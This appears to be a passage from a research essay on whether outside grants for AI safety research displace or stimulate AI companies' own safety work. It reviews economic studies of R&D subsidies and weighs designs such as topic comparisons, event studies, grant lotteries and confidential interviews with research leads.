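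A 1984 study by Frank Lichtenberg, described in the review, found that firms with more government contracts mostly spent more of their own money on research too. But when Lichtenberg looked at changes within each firm over time, the relationship turned negative. Firms that are good at research win contracts and also invest heavily themselves, so comparing firms with one another had hidden the crowding out.

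Wallsten (2000) dealt with the same problem in a US programme that makes federal agencies with large research budgets reserve part of them for grants to small firms. Wallsten needed an instrument, which is something that affected how many grants a firm won but was unrelated to the firm's own research plans, and used the size of the grant budget at the agencies to which each firm could apply. Agencies had to spend that budget, so a firm facing a larger one tended to win more grants. Wallsten estimated how much the budgets changed the number of grants, and then how much those extra grants changed the firms' own spending.

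In a plainer account of the study, *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten reports that each grant of about $500,000 reduced a firm's own research spending by about $530,000. That is an r of about −1.1, or slightly more than full crowding out. The estimate comes from only 81 firms, because only publicly traded firms had to publish their research spending. Wallsten's reported uncertainty implies a 95% confidence interval for r of roughly −2 to −0.2. The study is therefore good evidence that these firms cut their own research spending, but weaker evidence that they cut it dollar for dollar.

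Wars and military rivalries supply another instrument. When a country expands its military research, an industry that normally does much of that research gains more public funding than one that does little, whatever its companies were planning. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) used these predicted gains to isolate the effect of public money, drawing on data on French firms and on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They found crowding in. Other research since 2000 has also tended to find that subsidies raise company research rather than replace it.

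### Research done outside the firms

Funders of AI safety mostly pay universities and nonprofits, so studies of subsidies to firms are an imperfect guide to how AI companies would respond. A firm that wins a grant for a project already in its budget can withdraw its own money immediately. When the grant goes to a university, an AI company can't respond until it hears about the work, and it may want to see results before changing its plans.

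Andrew Toole, who co-wrote the 1999 review, studied a closer parallel in how publicly funded research at universities and other institutions outside the industry affected US drug companies' research. He followed seven medical fields for 15 years, controlling for lasting differences between fields and for shocks common to all fields in a given year. A 10% increase in the stock of public basic research led to about 5% more company research, but only after six to eight years.

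Toole did not correct for the possibility that public money went to fields that already looked promising. The review argues that the long delay makes this a minor problem, though Toole was partly judging his own work there. But the promise that attracts public funders to a field could still be attracting companies seven years later.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, handled this problem better. Quirks in the peer-review rules of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, sometimes gave one research area more money than another for reasons unrelated to its promise. Using only those differences, they estimated that an extra $10 million of public funding led to 2.3 more private-sector patents. The result doesn't give a value for r, because companies could have produced the extra patents by spending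 more or by getting more from the same budget.

The medical results favour crowding in, but drug companies can turn a public discovery into a product and patent it. An AI company can profit similarly from a method that makes its chatbot more reliable. It gains much less from a proof that some future system would be safe, so a positive response in medicine doesn't imply one for safety research with little commercial use.

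These studies also had data that AI safety lacks. Wallsten had data on hundreds of small firms, and Toole had data on about a hundred combinations of field and year. Many studies in the review used company research spending collected by the US National Science Foundation. In the most convincing studies, public money changed for reasons largely unrelated to the firms' plans. In AI safety, a handful of companies do most of the relevant work, no official survey records what they spend on it, and the largest funder is expanding because of the same progress that drives the companies.

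### Comparing research topics

Toole's approach could work with safety topics in place of medical fields. An analyst would compare company work on topics that gained outside money with company work on topics that didn't. Events that affect all safety research equally, such as a new law or a boom in investment, would not bias the comparison.

Some topics would grow faster than others anyway, because companies have more reason to work on them. Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for each topic: a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation, and more useful products. Robustness research, for example, helps a company sell AI for uses such as surgery and driving, where failures are serious. Research on model organisms, which are models trained to misbehave, could increase a company's legal liability by proving that it knew of a danger.

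| Topic | Company papers, January 2022 – July 2024 | What the incentives suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | continued strong interest |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | continued strong interest |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | continued strong interest |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 | continued strong interest |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | some growth |
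| Honesty | 3 | some growth |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 | some growth |
| Control (limiting harm from a model with the wrong goals) | 0 | some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | little change in incentives |
| Model organisms | 1 | little change in incentives |
| Risks from interacting AI systems | 0 | little change in incentives |

The study would then have four steps:

1. Before looking at any results, sort the topics into groups that the incentives suggest would grow at similar rates.
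2. Record how much outside money reached each topic each year.
3. Count the different company employees who signed a paper on each topic each year.
4. Within each group, compare the change in topics that gained money with the change in topics that didn't.

The main assumption is that company work on both sets of topics would have grown at the same rate without the outside money. If company authors rose from 10 to 12 in the funded topics and from 10 to 18 in the others, the funded topics would have a third fewer company authors than the 18 expected under this assumption, and the analyst would report crowding out.

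That conclusion could easily be wrong, because funders don't choose topics at random. Delaney and colleagues advise them to consider what companies are likely to do, to avoid paying for the same work twice. Funders who follow this advice will favour topics that companies were going to neglect. Company work on those topics will then grow slowly whether or not it responds to the money, so a comparison with other topics will suggest crowding out even if none happened. Grouping topics by incentive reduces this bias only to the extent that researchers judge the incentives correctly.

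Companies also influence outside research. Google DeepMind ran a competition for methods of making models forget, and more than a thousand teams entered. If a foundation funded some of those teams, outside money and company interest would rise together, but the increase would have started with the company.

Companies that move staff between topics create another problem. In the earlier example, a company responded to $20 million of outside money for interpretability by moving $20 million of its own to another safety topic, so r was 0 for the company as a whole. But the gap between its spending on the two topics changed by $40 million, so the study's estimate would be r = −2.

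The neglected topics are also poor places to look for crowding out, because companies have so little work there to cut. By 2024 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had committed £59 million to one approach within safety by design that tries to prove mathematically that a system's risk is below a set limit. The three leading companies had published two papers in the whole category in more than two and a half years, so even if they had abandoned it, the drop would have been too small to notice. Crowding in would be easier to see, because any steady flow of company papers would be new.

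AI control is a good candidate for such a test. Delaney and colleagues predicted in 2024 that companies would be more likely to take it up if outside researchers showed it was promising, which is a prediction of crowding in made before the result was known. To test it, an analyst would need to check whether company work on control grew faster than work on similar topics where outsiders had made less progress, and whether it grew only after the outside results appeared.

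The 80 papers average only 1.1 per company, topic and year, across three companies, nine topics with at least one paper and about 2.6 years. Two topics account for 50 of the papers. Anthropic wrote roughly two-thirds of the interpretability papers, so a comparison involving that topic is partly a comparison between companies. The seven smallest topics have 11 papers in total. Fixing a fault in the search code had added 19 papers to the study's total, so one programming error could change the count by more than all the company work on those seven topics.

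Pooling topics helps, but the comparison could still miss a large response. Suppose half of the three companies' 38 safety papers in 2025 were on topics that then gained outside money. Company papers on those topics would have to fall by more than four-fifths the next year for the comparison to detect the drop reliably. Even with three years of data both before and after the funding increase, the drop would have to be about 57%.

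### Before and after a funding round

Another approach is to check whether company behaviour changes around the dates of one large grant programme. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which announced its projects in February 2026, is a natural candidate. Job postings are the best early proxy of a response, and papers could show a later response to the projects' results.

An analyst would have to save the companies' careers pages every week, starting well before the announcement, and sort the safety roles by topic using a fixed rule. A single snapshot, like the one Denain and Hutcheson took in early March 2026, can't show a change. They also found postings most informative about new projects, because a role on an existing product may expand it or merely maintain it. The same probably applies to research, where an advertisement for a company's first researcher on a topic is clearer evidence than another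 vacancy in a team of 50.

The main assumption is that nothing else changed the companies' hiring in the same weeks. This was false in February 2026, when reporters learned that OpenAI had closed its Mission Alignment team. In the same month OpenAI announced its own grant to the Alignment Project, so it knew about the extra projects before the public did. Lichtenberg noticed a similar problem with government contracts, where firms did research in advance to qualify, so part of the response came before the award.

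To judge how often such coincidences occur, researchers can repeat the analysis on dates when no funder announced anything. If safety postings fell by 20% after the real announcement, but fell by at least as much after six of 20 such dates, the fall would be unremarkable. This check accounts for ordinary fluctuations in hiring, but it can't rule out that a single large event in the same month as the announcement caused the fall.

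The Alignment Project is also small compared with the companies, with at most about $29 million of funding besides their own contributions. If the companies spend $500 million a year on safety, and that outside money replaced their spending dollar for dollar within one year, their spending would fall by less than 6%. At a company with about ten safety vacancies, a proportional drop would be roughly half a vacancy.

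A longer window would allow more time for a response, but it would also include more unrelated events. If AI companies reacted as slowly as Toole's drug companies, a grant made in 2026 would have its effect in 2032 or later. AI research moves faster than drug development, so the delay is probably shorter, but nobody has measured it.

A better test would be a sudden loss of outside money for reasons unrelated to AI. The closest example is the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose failure in November 2022 ended grants from its charitable arm, the Future Fund, including some for AI safety. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and every leading company soon changed its plans. FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic, so its failure affected a frontier company directly. An analyst could still look for smaller cases, such as a donor who stops giving because of a divorce or a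 fall in an unrelated share price.

### Choosing grants by lottery

A funder could create the missing comparison by choosing some grants at random, as in a drug trial. Wallsten supports a proposal by the economist Adam Jaffe for agencies to do this with a small part of their grants. Researchers usually do this to learn how grants affect their recipients. To study crowding, the funder would track what AI companies do on the same topics.

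The funder would select proposals that reviewers consider about equally good, each on a topic narrow enough for someone to recognise company work on it, and would fund half of them by lottery. For several years, people who didn't know which proposals had won would use papers and job postings to record how many company staff worked on each topic. Because chance would decide which topics got money, companies' existing plans should on average be the same for funded and unfunded topics.

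The lottery may not create the difference in funding that the design assumes. Outside funding is growing so fast that a good proposal that loses may soon find another backer. If 60% of the losers did, the funding gap between the two groups would be only 40% of what was intended, and the measured effect would shrink to 40% of its true size. Dividing the estimate by 0.4 would correct for this, but it would also make the random error 2.5 times as large.

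The more serious difficulty is that the grants are small, so few company papers would fall on the topics they fund. Suppose a funder chooses 30 of 60 proposals, each covering one of about 100 topics in company safety research. The three leading companies, which together publish 38 papers a year, would publish about 23 papers on the funded topics in two years and about 23 on the unfunded ones. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if company papers on the funded topics fell by two-thirds or doubled.

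The Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000 (about $600,000) is too small to cause a fall that large. If companies spend $500 million a year across the 100 topics, they spend $10 million on each topic in two years. A grant that fully crowded out company spending, dollar for dollar, would lower spending on its topic by 6%. To detect that, the study would need about 4,200 company papers in each group instead of 23.

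The study could detect full crowding out if the grants were larger. If each of the 30 winners received about $6.7 million, full crowding out would cut company spending on the funded topics by two-thirds. The lottery would cost about $200 million, a fifth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026. It is unclear whether anyone could find 60 worthwhile topics able to absorb grants that large. The study would also measure only the response within topics, so it would miss money that a company moved elsewhere.

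A funder unwilling to reject good proposals by lottery has two weaker options. It could fund all of them but choose at random which start a year early, though a year gives companies little time to respond. Or it could compare proposals just above its cut-off with those just below. Wallsten recommends that agencies publish their near-winners to allow this comparison. The Alignment Project turned down more than 700 applications, so it should have many near-winners if its reviewers kept comparable scores.

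### Asking research leads

People who run safety teams know things that no outside proxy captures, such as which projects they dropped after a university group published first. A trusted third party could interview them in confidence and publish only industry totals.

Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports a study in which senior research officials at 25 large chemical, oil, electrical equipment and metals firms estimated how their firms' own spending on energy research would respond to a change in federal support.

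| Change in federal support | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more dollar | +6 cents | +6 cents | 0 | +12 cents |
| One dollar less | −25 cents | −25 cents | −19 cents | −69 cents |

Company money moved in the same direction as federal money for both increases and cuts, which is crowding in, but the response to a cut was almost six times as large. Mansfield advises considerable caution about that difference. If something similar were true of AI safety, a study of a funding increase would provide little evidence about what companies would do after a cut.

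The officials also estimated that their firms would have paid for about 3% of the federally funded work anyway. In a separate sample of individual projects, the estimate was about 20%. For AI, it would be safer to ask about particular projects as well as overall budgets, and to publish both results.

The energy study also looked for work that the grants had prompted. *Effects of Federal Support on Company-Financed R and D*, a fuller account by Mansfield and Lorne Switzer, reports that in about a third of the projects, the federal work suggested further research that the firm then paid for itself. The share was 44% when the idea came from the firm, alone or jointly with the government, and 15% when it came from the government alone. AI companies may likewise be more likely to build on outside work that their own staff helped plan. But the federal money in this study went to the firms themselves,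 so the percentages may not apply to university research.

Interviewers could go through a list of outside projects with staff at AI companies and ask which company projects each one had ended, shrunk or prompted, and how many months of staff time were involved. If $40 million of outside research had led companies to drop $10 million of work and begin $6 million, r would be −0.1. Interviewers should also ask what happened to the staff from the dropped projects, because if they moved to other safety work, the company's total effort didn't fall.

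This method depends on honest answers, and people have reasons not to give them. Wallsten criticises official reviews of the small-business programme for relying on surveys of firms that had received grants. A firm that hopes for another grant won't readily say that it didn't need the last one, and 61 of the 513 firms in Wallsten's data had won more than ten grants each in three years. AI companies recruit people whom outside funders have trained, so they too have an interest in saying that the funding helps. They would also be reluctant to admit cutting safety work, since the admission could be used against them in a lawsuit. Grantmakers and grant recipients are also biased towards reporting crowding in.

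Even an honest research lead may not know whether outside work affected the company's decisions. People can remember cancelling a project, but they won't have a memory of one that nobody proposed because a university was already doing it. They may also credit a well-known outside paper for a decision they had already made.

Collecting forecasts in advance would reduce both problems, because nobody would have to admit to a cut or reconstruct an old decision. Before a large funding round, each research lead could give the third party a sealed forecast of how many people would work on each topic over the next two years if outside funding stayed the same. The third party would later compare the forecasts with actual staff numbers, which the company would still have to report truthfully.

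Firms in some industries have been good at such forecasts. Mansfield compared 218 forecasts that 54 firms made of their engineering employment with the number of engineers they later employed. In chemicals and petroleum, two-year forecasts were wrong by only about 5% on average. Errors were much larger in aerospace, which depended on government programmes that were hard to predict. AI companies that plan to grow by more than half in a year are probably more like aerospace firms. But if their safety leads could forecast staffing to within 5%, the forecasts would be nearly precise enough to detect the 8% fall that full crowding out of $40 million would cause.
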